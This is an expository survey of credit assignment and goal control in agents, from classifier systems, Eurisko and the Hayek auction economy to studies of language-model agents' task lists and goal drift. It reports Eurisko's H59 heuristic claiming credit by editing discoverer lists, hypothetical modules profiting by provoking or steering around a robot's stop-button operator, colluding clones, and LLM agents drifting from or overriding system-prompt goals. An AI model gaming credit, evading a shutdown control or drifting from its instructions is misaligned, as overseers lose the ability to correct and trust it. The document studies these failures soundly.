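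Rules whose conditions match the situation bid for the right to act. *A Critical Review of Classifier Systems* gives the formula as

$$\text{bid} = \beta \times \text{specificity} \times \text{strength}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant well below 1 and specificity is the proportion of the rule's condition that isn't wildcards. The system draws the winners by lottery, with better chances for higher bids. Each winner's bid goes into a "bucket", and the rules that won at the previous step share the contents equally. A reward from outside goes to the rule that produced the last output.

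Suppose a delivery takes three rules, one per step, and earns a reward of 40. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a fifth of its strength.

| After delivery | Open the door | Ride the lift | Hand over the parcel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 136 |
| 3 | 100.8 | 110.4 | 148.8 |
| 4 | 102.7 | 118.1 | 159.0 |
| 5 | 105.8 | 126.3 | 167.2 |
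| Long run | 200 | 200 | 200 |

On the second delivery, the handover rule bids a fifth of 120, which is 24. The lift rule pays 20 to the door rule and then receives these 24 units, so its strength rises to 104. No rule acted before the door rule, so the door rule's payment leaves the system. In the long run, every rule has a strength of 200 and bids 40, the same amount it receives. By then, the door rule's bid predicts a reward that arrives two steps later.

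The forecast takes longer to reach rules earlier in the chain. The handover rule reaches a strength of 190 after 11 deliveries, the lift rule after 18 and the door rule after 25. In a chain of twenty such rules, the first would need more than 100 deliveries to reach that strength. *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) is about this problem of assigning credit across long sequences of rules.

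Because bids turn into forecasts, a designer can't also use them as priorities. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that a rule goes broke unless the rules that follow it bid more on average than it does. A human programmer would naturally give an urgent rule a high bid, whatever comes after it. Suppose the robot's stop rule starts with a strength of 500, so it bids 100 when the operator presses the button. Once the robot has stopped, it can only wait, and the waiting rule bids 5, so the stop rule has paid 100 and received 5. If the stop rule wins the first five times, its bid falls to 36, while the lift rule bids 40. On the sixth press, the robot is more likely to get into the lift than to stop.

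Stewart Wilson's later classifier system, XCS, rates a rule by how accurately it predicts its reward instead of by how much reward it collects. The stop rule could survive in XCS by correctly predicting a small reward. But if the system chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, the robot still takes the lift.

Sharing the bucket also rewards rules that don't help. If a rule that flashes the robot's lamp wins at the same step as the lift rule, each gets half of the handover rule's bid, or 20 units, though the lamp contributed nothing. A rule can even profit by doing damage. Suppose a rule makes the lift stop at every floor, and the late delivery earns only 30 units. The handover rule's bid eventually falls to 30 too, and the harmful rule collects 15 of it on every trip. Baum and Durdanovic compare this to a tragedy of the commons, in which a rule profits by being active at the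 right moment, whatever its effect on the system.

### The Eurisko heuristic that took credit

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had a similar problem with credit, although it used a score instead of a currency. Eurisko searched for new concepts and *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, in fields from set theory to a naval war game. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) explains that each item had a "worth" between 0 and 1,000, which partly reflected how little processor time it had wasted and how many interesting analogies it had led to. Other things being equal, Eurisko preferred rules with higher worth.

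One of the first heuristics Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see why it was so good. After monitoring it, he found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. In the end he set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system couldn't modify. (Another heuristic concluded that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should go. Eurisko chose that heuristic as one of the first to delete, which solved the problem.)

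A fixed supply of worth would not have stopped H59. Suppose each conjecture paid 100 units, divided equally among its listed discoverers. H59 could still add its name to every conjecture with one real discoverer and collect 50 units each time. The real discoverer would now lose those 50 units, which might make the theft easier to notice, but H59 would profit as long as it could edit the list. Stopping it requires a rule about who may edit the list, enforced by code that H59 can't modify.

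H59's readable score did help, because 999 was high enough to make Lenat investigate. But the score alone made H59 look like the best heuristic in the system, and he had to watch it work to find out that it wasn't.

### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum concluded that both Eurisko and Holland's systems lacked property rights. His alternative, named Hayek, is an economy of small computer programs. In its first version, which Baum, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), described, the price of a module's turn learns to estimate the future reward from using that module. Baum and Durdanovic's version of 2000 works as follows:

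1. Every module simulates its program on the current state of the world and estimates the value of the state it would reach.
2. It bids that estimate, or all its wealth if it has less.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and becomes the owner of the world. Only the owner can act.
4. The owner carries out its program. It keeps any reward and also receives the winning bid in the next auction.

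Suppose the door module buys the parcel robot's world for 20 units, opens the door and sells the world to the lift module for 28. The lift module sells it for 35 to the handover module, which delivers the parcel and collects 40. The three make profits of 8, 7 and 5. Now suppose another module rides to the basement, where the best bid is only 10. To win the auction at the lift, it has to pay more than 28, so it loses more than 18 units each time and soon goes broke.

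Three conditions are supposed to make this work: everything of value belongs to some module, every sale is voluntary, and whatever one module pays, another receives. The owner can refuse to sell by outbidding the others, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. Baum and Durdanovic argue that if modules make only profitable deals under these conditions, a new module can earn money only by increasing what the whole system gets from the world. No module can do what H59 did, because modules can't edit the ownership records. Hayek's property rights therefore depend on protected code, as Lenat's remedy did.

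Rich modules create mutated copies of themselves, give them starting capital and take about a tenth of the copies' profits. The system deletes modules whose wealth falls below their starting capital. Each module also pays a tiny tax on the instructions it executes, so wasteful programs do worse.

#### Stacking blocks

Baum and Durdanovic's main test was a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. One stack is a template. The learner has to copy it using the blocks in the other three, moving one block at a time, and then declare the copy finished. A correct copy of an $n$-block template earns $n$ units, and anything else earns nothing. The system started from random programs and practised on small puzzles first.

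In some runs the modules could use a hand-written function that counts how many blocks, from the bottom up, already match the template. The largest templates each method could handle were:

| Method | Without the counting function | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hayek | About 50 blocks | 100 blocks almost always, and 200 in nearly 90% of cases in the best run |
| Hayek, winner drawn by lottery | At most 6 | At most 6 |
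| Neural network trained to evaluate positions | 4 | 8 |

The neural network had an easier version of the task, in which the experimenters signaled when the copy was complete. Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs without an economy, reliably solved problems of at most four or five blocks. When Baum and Durdanovic gave Hayek an instruction that chooses between two pieces of code at random, it evolved the counting function on its own. But this version ran so slowly that after a week the system consistently solved problems of only 20 blocks.

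With the counting function, more than a thousand modules divided the work. "Cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy. Hundreds of "stackers" each tried a different way of adding blocks. They bid in proportion to the number of correct blocks they would leave, so the one that made the most progress won. "Closers" declared the copy finished. No module had to encode the whole plan, and the reward arrived only after hundreds of them had acted.

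Hayek did less well on other puzzles. It learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube, then stopped improving because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to find by mutation. On Rush Hour, a game of sliding cars out of a traffic jam, it solved 15 of 40 commercial puzzles across all runs but never more than nine in a single run.

The system performed worse when its economic rules were broken. When money entered from outside, sometimes because of bugs, the modules learned to collect it and stopped cooperating on the puzzle. When the tax was too high, money drained out and the economy collapsed into nearly random programs. The system never got past six blocks in the lottery runs, which Baum and Durdanovic treat as a violation of property rights because the owner can't be sure of keeping the world by bidding more.

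The money experiments support the theory, although Baum and Durdanovic don't say how many runs they did. The lottery result is harder to interpret. If the best of 1,000 modules bids 50 and all the others bid 40, a lottery weighted by bid picks the best one only about once in 800 auctions. The system might have failed because it rarely used its best module, whether or not the modules' property was secure.

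### Auctions that reward honest bids

Baum and Durdanovic argued that selfish modules would serve the whole system, but didn't prove it. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues knew of no proof for any earlier scheme, and in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) they set out to design an auction for which they could prove it.

Making the winner pay its own bid rewards bidding low. Suppose the lift module expects 30 units from acting and the ramp module expects 20. The lift module does best by bidding 21. It wins and keeps 9, but the module that brought the robot to this junction gets only 21 for a position worth 30.

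Chang and colleagues use a *Vickrey auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The lift module can now bid 30 and pay 20. A lower bid never reduces the price and may lose the auction, while a higher one can only make it win at a loss. The profit of the winning module $i$ at time $t$ is

$$U_i = r_t + \gamma \max_k b^k_{t+1} - \max_{j \ne i} b^j_t$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward, $b^k_{t+1}$ is module $k$'s bid in the next auction, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later income. The last term is the price.

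In this formula, the previous winner receives the highest bid, but the new winner pays only the second-highest. At the robot's junction, the previous winner gets 30 and the lift module pays 20, so the auction creates 10 units. The lift module could bid 300 at no extra cost, which would make the junction look ten times as valuable as it is. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. They prevent it by *cloning* the modules, so that at least two can perform each action. If both lift modules bid 30, the highest and second-highest bids are equal, and the auction neither creates nor destroys money.

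They proved that honest bidding is then a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no module can gain by changing only its own bid. An honest bid equals the total reward the system can expect if that module acts now and the best modules act afterwards, so honest bids make the whole system behave optimally. This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single auction with known values, where honesty is best whatever the others do. Here a module's income depends on later bids, so honesty is guaranteed to be best only if the others are honest too.

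Bad equilibria also exist. In Chang and colleagues' example, winning is worth 1 to one module, which bids 100, and 2 to the other, which bids 0. The first module wins and makes a profit because it pays only the other's bid of 0. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so it has no reason to change its bid. Adding clones that bid 0 doesn't remove this equilibrium, since they would also have to pay 100. But clones can make the equilibrium harder to learn. In one of the experiments, a module and its clone had the same bidding settings, so a module that bid 100 would usually have faced a price near 100.

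#### What the experiments found

The first simulation had four actions with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Cloned modules bid closest to these values, and the system with clones chose best. In the second simulation, the system had to move right along a row of positions to earn 0.8 at the end. Systems without clones failed to find the best policy. When the auction created money, even cloned modules produced bubbles, and the module for moving left outbid the one for moving right. The most efficient learner used clones and gave the previous winner exactly what the new winner paid, which was the second-highest bid.

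Chang and colleagues then gave the system ready-made skills for opening a red door and reaching a green or blue goal. The system first learned that reaching the green goal brought a reward, then had to adapt when only the blue goal did. It adapted considerably faster than a single neural network choosing among the same skills. Fewer of its internal settings changed than in the single network, which suggests that learning about one skill disturbed the others less, although the researchers say their analysis isn't comprehensive. In a final test, the system chose rotations and shifts to straighten images of digits so that an existing program could recognise them, and succeeded about 93% of the time.

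These experiments show that modules can learn useful bids from a shared reward. They don't test the parcel robot's main difficulty, because each task had one source of reward and the designers supplied the actions.

### Hypotheses that bid to decide

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use an auction for a different purpose, which is to define what it means for an agent with limited computing power to choose rationally. They ask what an agent should learn over a long series of decisions, whereas Russell and Subramanian had asked designers to find the best program for a given machine.

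At each decision the agent picks an option and estimates its reward, between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* does the same, recommending an option and promising a reward. The agent is rational, relative to a set of hypotheses, if it meets two conditions. The first is that it doesn't overestimate in the long run. If $e_t$ is its estimate and $r_t$ its reward at decision $t$, then

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

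The second condition is about hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. The agent may ignore such a hypothesis infinitely often only if it has good evidence against it. It has to keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendation, and the hypothesis's record on those tests,

$$\sum_{t \in \text{tests}} (r_t - p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the promise, has to fall without limit over the times when the agent rejects it.

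Suppose one hypothesis recommends the lift and promises 0.8, but the lift is crowded and the robot earns only 0.5. After ten tests, the hypothesis's record is −3, and it falls with every test, so the robot is allowed to reject this hypothesis. Another hypothesis recommends the ramp and promises 0.6, which the robot always earns when it takes the ramp. This hypothesis's record stays at 0, so the robot can reject it only finitely many times. From some point on, the robot's own estimate must therefore be at least 0.6. Since the robot is not allowed to overestimate, it must earn at least 0.6 on average, which means taking the ramp on nearly every trip.

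Oesterheld and colleagues prove this in general. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees a given reward, it will earn at least that much on average in the long run. It will also earn at least the average reward of an option whose results look random to it. For example, if one option's reward is a distant binary digit of π, which the agent can't predict, and the other's is a known amount, the agent learns to choose the digit when the known amount is below one half.

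They build such an agent from an auction to show that one can exist. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money and eventually can't win.

Unlike Hayek, this auction adds money. Every hypothesis gets an allowance, so one that has bad luck early on can eventually bid again. Each hypothesis's total allowance must grow without limit, while the average amount handed out per decision shrinks to zero. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(n i^2)$ at decision $n$.

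The guarantees hold only in the limit, and an agent may take a very long time to get close to it. Suppose the first hypothesis reliably promises and earns 0.5, while the tenth could earn 0.6 but has no money. The tenth has to save more than 0.5 before it can win. With the example allowance, that takes about 3 × 10²¹ decisions. An allowance of $1/(\sqrt{n}\, i^2)$ also meets the requirements and takes about 660, although it lets the agent overestimate more in the meantime. The theory permits both allowances, so the designer has to choose one that makes the robot usable. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the theory can help build better real-world systems.

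Their agent also considers only the reward for the present decision. If charging earns nothing now and a delivery earns 0.6, the robot keeps delivering until its battery runs out. Hayek's payments between modules address this, because a module that charges the battery can sell the charged robot to a module that delivers parcels.

### When does local profit match the system's goals?

These designs work best when several modules compete for each job. Suppose only one module can use the lift, which is worth 40 to it, and the next-best bid is 15. In a Vickrey auction that conserves money, the lift module pays 15 to the module that opened the lobby door and keeps a profit of 25. If leaving the parcel at reception earns 20 immediately, the reception module outbids the door module, so the robot never reaches the lift and earns 20 instead of 40. Chang and colleagues built a small world with this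 kind of trap, in which a system could get stuck repeating one move forever. Adding clones of each module led it to a better result.

But clones also have a reason to collude. When two lift modules both bid 40 honestly, the winner pays 40 and neither makes a profit. If they took turns, with one staying out, the winner would pay 15 and keep 25. Chang and colleagues' equilibrium rules out gains for a module that changes its bid alone, but not for two that change together. Oesterheld and colleagues' work suggests that modules could sustain such an arrangement even if, like Chang's, they care only about the current auction. They prove that two of their agents, each concerned only with its present reward, can settle into almost any pattern that gives both more than they could guarantee themselves, including cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Taking turns in the auction meets that description,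 though the theorem shows only that such learners exist, not that typical modules would behave this way.

Ownership makes credit more accurate, but only where the system tries the alternatives. Suppose a module that flashes a lamp competes with one that presses the lift button, and pressing the button is worth 28 whether or not the lamp has flashed. The lamp module must pay at least 28 to win and can sell for only 28, so Hayek's tax slowly bankrupts it. A discount on later income has the same effect, since flashing first delays the reward. Monash University's lecture slides *FIT4012 Evolutionary Simulation and Synthesis* include such a discount in a version of the bucket brigade. If a single module does both, however, the auction pays for the two actions together, so the flash disappears only if a mutation removes it and the shorter program wins.

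Even a perfect market only promotes behavior that earns reward. The stop rule went broke because stopping earned nothing. Suppose the designer pays 50 units whenever the robot stops after the operator presses the button. The stop module will now pay up to 50 for a world in which the operator has just pressed the button. If blocking a doorway reliably makes the operator press it, a module that blocks doorways can bid nearly 50, beat the lift module's 28, and earn currency for causing an emergency through the same payments that reward a rule for preparing a delivery.

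The designer could fine modules for driving on after the operator presses the stop button, instead of paying the robot to stop. Modules would then earn nothing by provoking the operator, but they could still profit by avoiding the operator. If the operator presses the button on one trip in four and each press loses the robot the delivery, a position worth 28 units with the operator out of reach is worth only 21 with the operator nearby. A module that steers the robot around the operator therefore makes a profit if the detour costs less than 7 units.

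## Do language-model agents with written task lists work this way?

Every design described so far uses a fixed procedure to choose what the agent works on next. An agent built on a large language model leaves most of that choice to a trained neural network, which predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. A program called a *harness* sends the model text that includes the goal list, carries out any action specified in the reply, adds the result to the text and repeats.

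Suppose the parcel robot runs on a language model, and its designers write "deliver parcels (60), keep the battery charged (30), obey the stop command (10)" at the top of the prompt. No code converts the 60 into processor cycles. The numbers affect behaviour only through how the network responds to them, which depends on its training and the rest of the prompt. The model might well treat the 10 as a sign that the stop command hardly matters.

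### A production system with a network inside

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), by Theodore Sumers and colleagues, connects these agents to older symbolic designs. It places the language model at the core of a larger architecture with separate memories. The agent can act on the outside world, or it can act internally by retrieving information from long-term memory, reasoning about what is in working memory, or storing something new. A repeated decision cycle selects these actions, much as Soar's cycle selects operators.

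The comparison extends beyond memory to how actions are chosen. The *Position Paper* (2025) on collaboration between people and AI agents explains that Sumers and colleagues treat language models as probabilistic production systems, which propose, evaluate, select and execute actions. An ordinary production rule fires whenever its conditions hold, such as 15% battery and a free charger. A language model given text reporting those conditions instead assigns a probability to each possible continuation, perhaps 90% to "go to the charger" and 10% to all the others combined.

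A Soar programmer who dislikes the robot's decision can find the rule or preference behind it. In a language model, the equivalent of that rule is spread across billions of learned numbers. The working memory is easier to read than Soar's, since it's ordinary text, but the process that acts on it is much harder to read. (Mikeda and Goertzel's conversational design scores and selects an action before it produces any words. In most language-model agents, the network that produces the words also makes the choice.)

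### Working through a list

BabyAGI, a short program that Yohei Nakajima released in 2023, is an agent built entirely around a task list. The user supplies an objective, such as "find out why parcels reach the fourth floor late". The program sends the first task to a model, stores the result, prompts for new tasks based on that result, and then prompts for a better ordering of the whole list. KDnuggets' *Baby AGI* (2023) calls these steps execution, creation and prioritization "agents", although each is a function that sends a prompt to a model. According to Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, the loop runs until the list is empty or the program meets a stop condition.

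Priority in BabyAGI is just a task's position in a numbered list, which the model rewrites on every pass. If the model leaves "check the lift's fault log" out of its answer, the task disappears, even though nothing in the program explicitly deleted it.

More recent agents let the model edit the list through *tools*, which are functions that the harness runs when the model asks for them. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) documents one such agent, which writes and tests software. Suppose its user wants it to fix the parcel robot's route planner:

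1. The model writes a plan to a file: find the fault, correct it, run the tests. The harness shows the plan to the user and asks for approval.
2. After approval, the harness turns the plan's steps into items on a task list.
3. The model marks "find the fault" as "doing". The harness allows only one such item, so if the model marks another, the first goes back to "todo".
4. The model calls other tools to search and edit files, and the harness adds the results to the text.
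5. The model marks the item as done and picks another. If it discovers a second fault, it can add a task or replace the whole list.
6. The model signals that it has finished, with a summary and a report of success or failure.

The limit of one active item resembles ACT-R's original goal buffer, but that buffer controlled which rules could fire, while the "doing" label only records which item the model has marked as current. The list tools, as described, don't check that the next edit contributes to that item, or that an item marked as done is finished.

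### Three kinds of scarcity

These agents have to ration at least three things, and people sometimes use the word "budget" for all of them.

| Resource | What limits it | What divides it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Space in the context window | The amount of text the model can take in at once | The harness, when it cuts or summarises old text |
| Tokens and money | A spending limit or a cap on the number of steps | Mostly the model, through how long it keeps working on something |
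| Attention weights | Each set of weights adds up to 1 | The network, which recalculates them for every token |

The *context window* is the closest thing these agents have to a conserved resource, since text that takes up space leaves less for other text. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 500 real software problems from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. With no method for shortening old text, an average of 78.7% of runs ended because they overflowed a 32,000-token window, compared with 8.7% for a 128,000-token window. Every shortening method eliminated overflows, and these methods raised the success rate by an average of 36 percentage points in the smaller window and about 3 in the larger one.

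None of this space is reserved for a particular goal. In the full version of Fan and colleagues' harness, once the text passes 60% of the usable window, code replaces bulky old tool results with short stubs. If the text still exceeds 85%, the model summarises the oldest part. The harness always keeps the original instructions and the most recent turns, and it adds a fresh copy of the task list every time it calls the model. But if an operator told the parcel robot halfway through its shift to stay out of the east corridor, that instruction would eventually become old text. The robot would then follow it only if the summary included it or the model had copied it onto the task list.

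Storing removed tool results outside the model's context may not help. Some versions of the harness did this and gave the model a tool to retrieve them. In more than half of the 64 settings with this tool, no model ever called it, and it didn't improve success. To use the tool, a model had to detect that something was missing, which is difficult when the details are no longer in its context.

Token use and spending grow faster than the number of turns because each call normally sends the accumulated text again. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 50 turns sends 1.275 million. At Fan and colleagues' price of $0.50 per million for their largest model, that run costs about $0.64 before any discount for repeated text, while a run of 25 turns costs about $0.16. A harness could give each goal its own token allowance and stop work when the allowance runs out, which would be close to a real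 currency. In Fan and colleagues' tests, however, the harness enforced the limits on the window, so the results don't show whether a model would respect a token budget stated only in its instructions.

### Why the "attention budget" isn't a currency

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from September 2025, says that language models have an "attention budget", and that every additional token uses some of it. As the text gets longer, models recall information from it less accurately, a problem known as *context rot*. Anthropic gives two reasons. A text of $n$ tokens contains $n^2$ pairs of tokens that the network may need to relate, so going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 raises the number of pairs from a million to ten billion. Models are also trained less on long texts, because shorter ones are more common in their training data.

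The network does have something with a fixed total. To process a token, each of its many *attention heads* gives every token it can see a score $s_i$ and turns the scores into weights:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each token. If the word "stop" in the robot's instructions has a score of 5 and 1,000 other tokens have a score of 0, "stop" gets 13% of that head's attention. With 10,000 other tokens, its share falls to 1.5%, even though its score is still 5. NARS priorities get diluted in the same way.

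But a goal can't store this 13% and use it later. The head recalculates its weights for the next token and may then give "stop" almost none. Other heads have different weights at the same moment, and a head can offset the dilution by giving "stop" a score of 7.3, which restores its share to 13%. A larger weight also doesn't get the stop command more processing, because the network normally performs the same sequence of operations on each token. The head assigns weights to tokens rather than goals, so the word "stop" in a log of lift journeys may compete with the word "stop" in the operator's command.

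Anthropic's budget is best understood as advice to engineers to find the smallest set of useful tokens. Anthropic describes a gradual decline in accuracy that varies between models, not a currency with units and an account for each holder. The recommended techniques all work on the text. A harness can summarise old messages, let the agent keep notes such as a to-do list outside the context window, or pass a subtask to another agent with a clean window. That agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. Delegating a subtask this way resembles CogPrime's requests for service, but the subtask gets a separate window instead of a share of the main agent's, and the operator pays for it.

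### Does having a list change anything?

Fan and colleagues tested this directly by running the same agents with and without a visible plan, using a 128,000-token window. These are the results on SWE-Bench Verified:

| Model | Success with a plan | Success without | Cost per task with a plan | Cost without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | $0.09 | $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | $0.34 | $0.25 |
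| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | $2.33 | $3.31 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | $3.14 | $4.65 |

The plan nearly doubled the smallest model's success rate, mainly by keeping it working for longer. Its median run rose from five turns to 40, and the share of runs that ended before it had edited anything fell from 69% to 28%. The two strongest models succeeded about as often with or without the plan, but the plan cut their costs by roughly 30%, mostly because they repeated fewer checks after editing the code. It seems to have helped them stop when they were done.

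It's less clear how much of this effect comes from the list itself. Switching the plan on also added instructions about planning, a reminder to start with a plan, and the tool for updating it. The smallest model might have kept going just because something in its text indicated that there was more to do. Giving a model the same instructions with a list of irrelevant items would help separate these explanations. Fan and colleagues also ran each task only once per setting, and of the four differences in success in the table, only the smallest model's was statistically significant.

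### What happens when people edit the plan?

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, changed the contents of a plan and looked at whether behaviour changed with it. They analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models. The standard plan, part of the agent's instructions, has four phases: look through the code, reproduce the fault with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. Nothing in the harness enforces it. They measured compliance as

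$$PC = (PPC \times POC \times PPF)^{1/3}$$

where $PPC$ is the share of planned phases that occur, $POC$ is the share that occur in the right order, and $PPF$ falls when the agent does kinds of things that aren't in the plan. Suppose the parcel robot's plan is to find the room, phone ahead, deliver the parcel and get a signature. It finds the room, charges its battery, delivers the parcel and leaves. Two of the four phases occur, in the right order, so the first two scores are 0.5. It performed one kind of action outside the plan, so the third is 4/5, and its compliance is 0.58. Skipping the signature was probably a mistake, but charging may have been exactly right, so the score measures departure from the plan and not the quality of the decision.

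When Liu and colleagues deleted the whole plan, the agents still followed parts of it, presumably because they had learned similar routines in training. Two of the models, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, also kept reproducing faults when the plan left out only the reproduction phase. When the plan moved patching ahead of reproduction, Devstral-small often reproduced the fault first anyway. Its order score was 0.75 on the problems it solved, compared with 0.99 when it received regular reminders of the standard plan. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to patching under the new order, but it also tended to do that with no plan, so the edit may not be the reason.

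An edit that looks harmless can have large side effects. Asking for a summary of the changes at the end made little difference to three of the models. With DeepSeek-R1, it led to malformed tool calls on 413 of 497 problems, and the success rate fell sharply. An operator couldn't have predicted this by reading the edited text.

One edit, repeating the standard plan every five steps, raised the success rates of all four models, but it clearly improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. This resembles how repeated retrieval strengthens a goal in Altmann and Trafton's model, except that here the harness repeats the plan.

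Editing an agent's priorities can strongly affect its next step. In *The Default Trap*, a 2026 study of 1,080 runs in settings such as retail and airline service, agents received one of two plans with different priorities or no plan. The plans shifted which information a model called Luna looked up first by 93 percentage points in the retail tasks. They shifted Gemini's choice by 100 points in the airline tasks, but by only 33 points in another group. Success rates barely changed with the first choice. Luna succeeded in 80% of the retail tasks without a plan and in 78% and 76% with the two plans, because a run also depends on later decisions.

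A designer who wants the agent to follow the list throughout can have code check each action against it. *Bridging Thought and Action* (2026) compares two versions of a language-model agent for robots in simulation. Both give the model access to a stored plan, but only one requires each tool call to fit it. If the parcel robot's current step were "charge the battery", a harness that enforces the plan could refuse a command to enter the lift. According to the study, the stored plan and the constraint both improved success, especially for open-source models on long tasks. However, 20 trials per task are too few to measure small differences, since a robot with a true success rate of 80% could easily score anywhere from 65% to 95%.

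### Do agents drift away from a written goal?

A goal can also lose its influence while its wording stays the same. In the technical report *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of the text, they told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Different stocks suited each goal, so an agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing.

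The agents then received news and emails that favoured the other goal without ever ordering them to switch. For instance, a pension fund might complain that green investments were costing it money. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that an agent put into the right stocks without this pressure, and $\phi_e$ the share with it, then

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

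An agent that goes from 80% to 60% has a drift of 0.2. When the goal was stated plainly, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Drift fell significantly in every case when the agent was told that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal.

That wording was not enough when the agent had to switch goals. In another test, the instructions told it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at choosing new ones. The result looks like goal alienation because a temporary means keeps directing behaviour, but the original goal is still in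 the text in full.

Arike and colleagues tried to find out why agents drifted from their goal. When they replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, most agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions can't explain much of the effect. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, but most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant, and copying random text is a rather artificial way to fail. If agents do copy their past behaviour, a written goal has to compete with the agent's own log as well as with the other goals on the list.

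### Newer models and inherited habits

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a more explicit prompt. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 steps of pressure.

The drift returned when newer models took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues had them continue for ten steps from the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its profit goal to its emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the written goal. Similarly, if the parcel robot's old model had skipped charging for 30 trips, a new model that inherited its log might skip it too, even if charging was on the task list. The effect depends on the setting, since almost all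 the models recovered from the same kind of handover in a simulated emergency room where agents had to put insured patients first.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) shows that a goal's content matters as well. Coding agents broke rules in their system prompts more often when the pressure appealed to a safety-related value, such as security over convenience. Three models drifted differently. For instance, GPT-5 mini drifted most strongly towards safety-related values, whereas Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will follow two rules equally well just because the prompt gives them the same emphasis.

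Menon and colleagues also tested directly what happens when an agent's goal is edited. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they changed the system prompt to say that its goal was to minimise emissions, without announcing the change, and ran ten more steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that writes out its reasoning before acting usually switched, which suggests that reasoning can help a model notice that its instructions conflict with its earlier actions.

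A model that passes this test may not prioritize its system prompt in other situations. When the system prompt set profit as the goal and a user message set low emissions, the Gemini models usually followed the user message, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time. The effect of an edit therefore depends on its position and the surrounding text, and a designer has to test it on the model the agent will use. In OpenCog, by contrast, moving currency to a goal changes the inputs to a known selection rule, regardless of the goal's content.

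Asking the agent what its goal is gives somewhat better evidence of what it is pursuing than reading its instructions. When Arike and colleagues asked at the end of each run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which hardly drifted, never named a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini named one in a large majority of runs. But in Menon and colleagues' tests, several models kept the stocks they had bought for the old goal after a switch, even though they identified the right goal and invested their new money accordingly.

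## How far can behaviour be predicted from goals and budgets?

A designer who calls an agent predictable may mean that they can read its current state, for instance that the parcel robot has 60 units on delivery and 30 on charging. They may instead mean that they can compute from that state which goal the robot will work on next, or that they can forecast its behaviour over the next hour or month.

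Even when a system's state is readable, its next choice can't always be computed from it. When the robot runs on a language model, its goal list is plain text, but the only way to find out how the model will respond is to run it. Older architectures have a milder version of this problem. According to *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017), cognitive architectures and the models built on them are typically ad hoc constructs, which makes them hard to reason about formally. If the written theory leaves a detail open, the next step depends on how a programmer filled it in. The paper therefore formally defines the core of ACT-R and translates ACT-R models into Constraint Handling Rules, a logic-based language, so that the translation allows exactly the same steps as the original.

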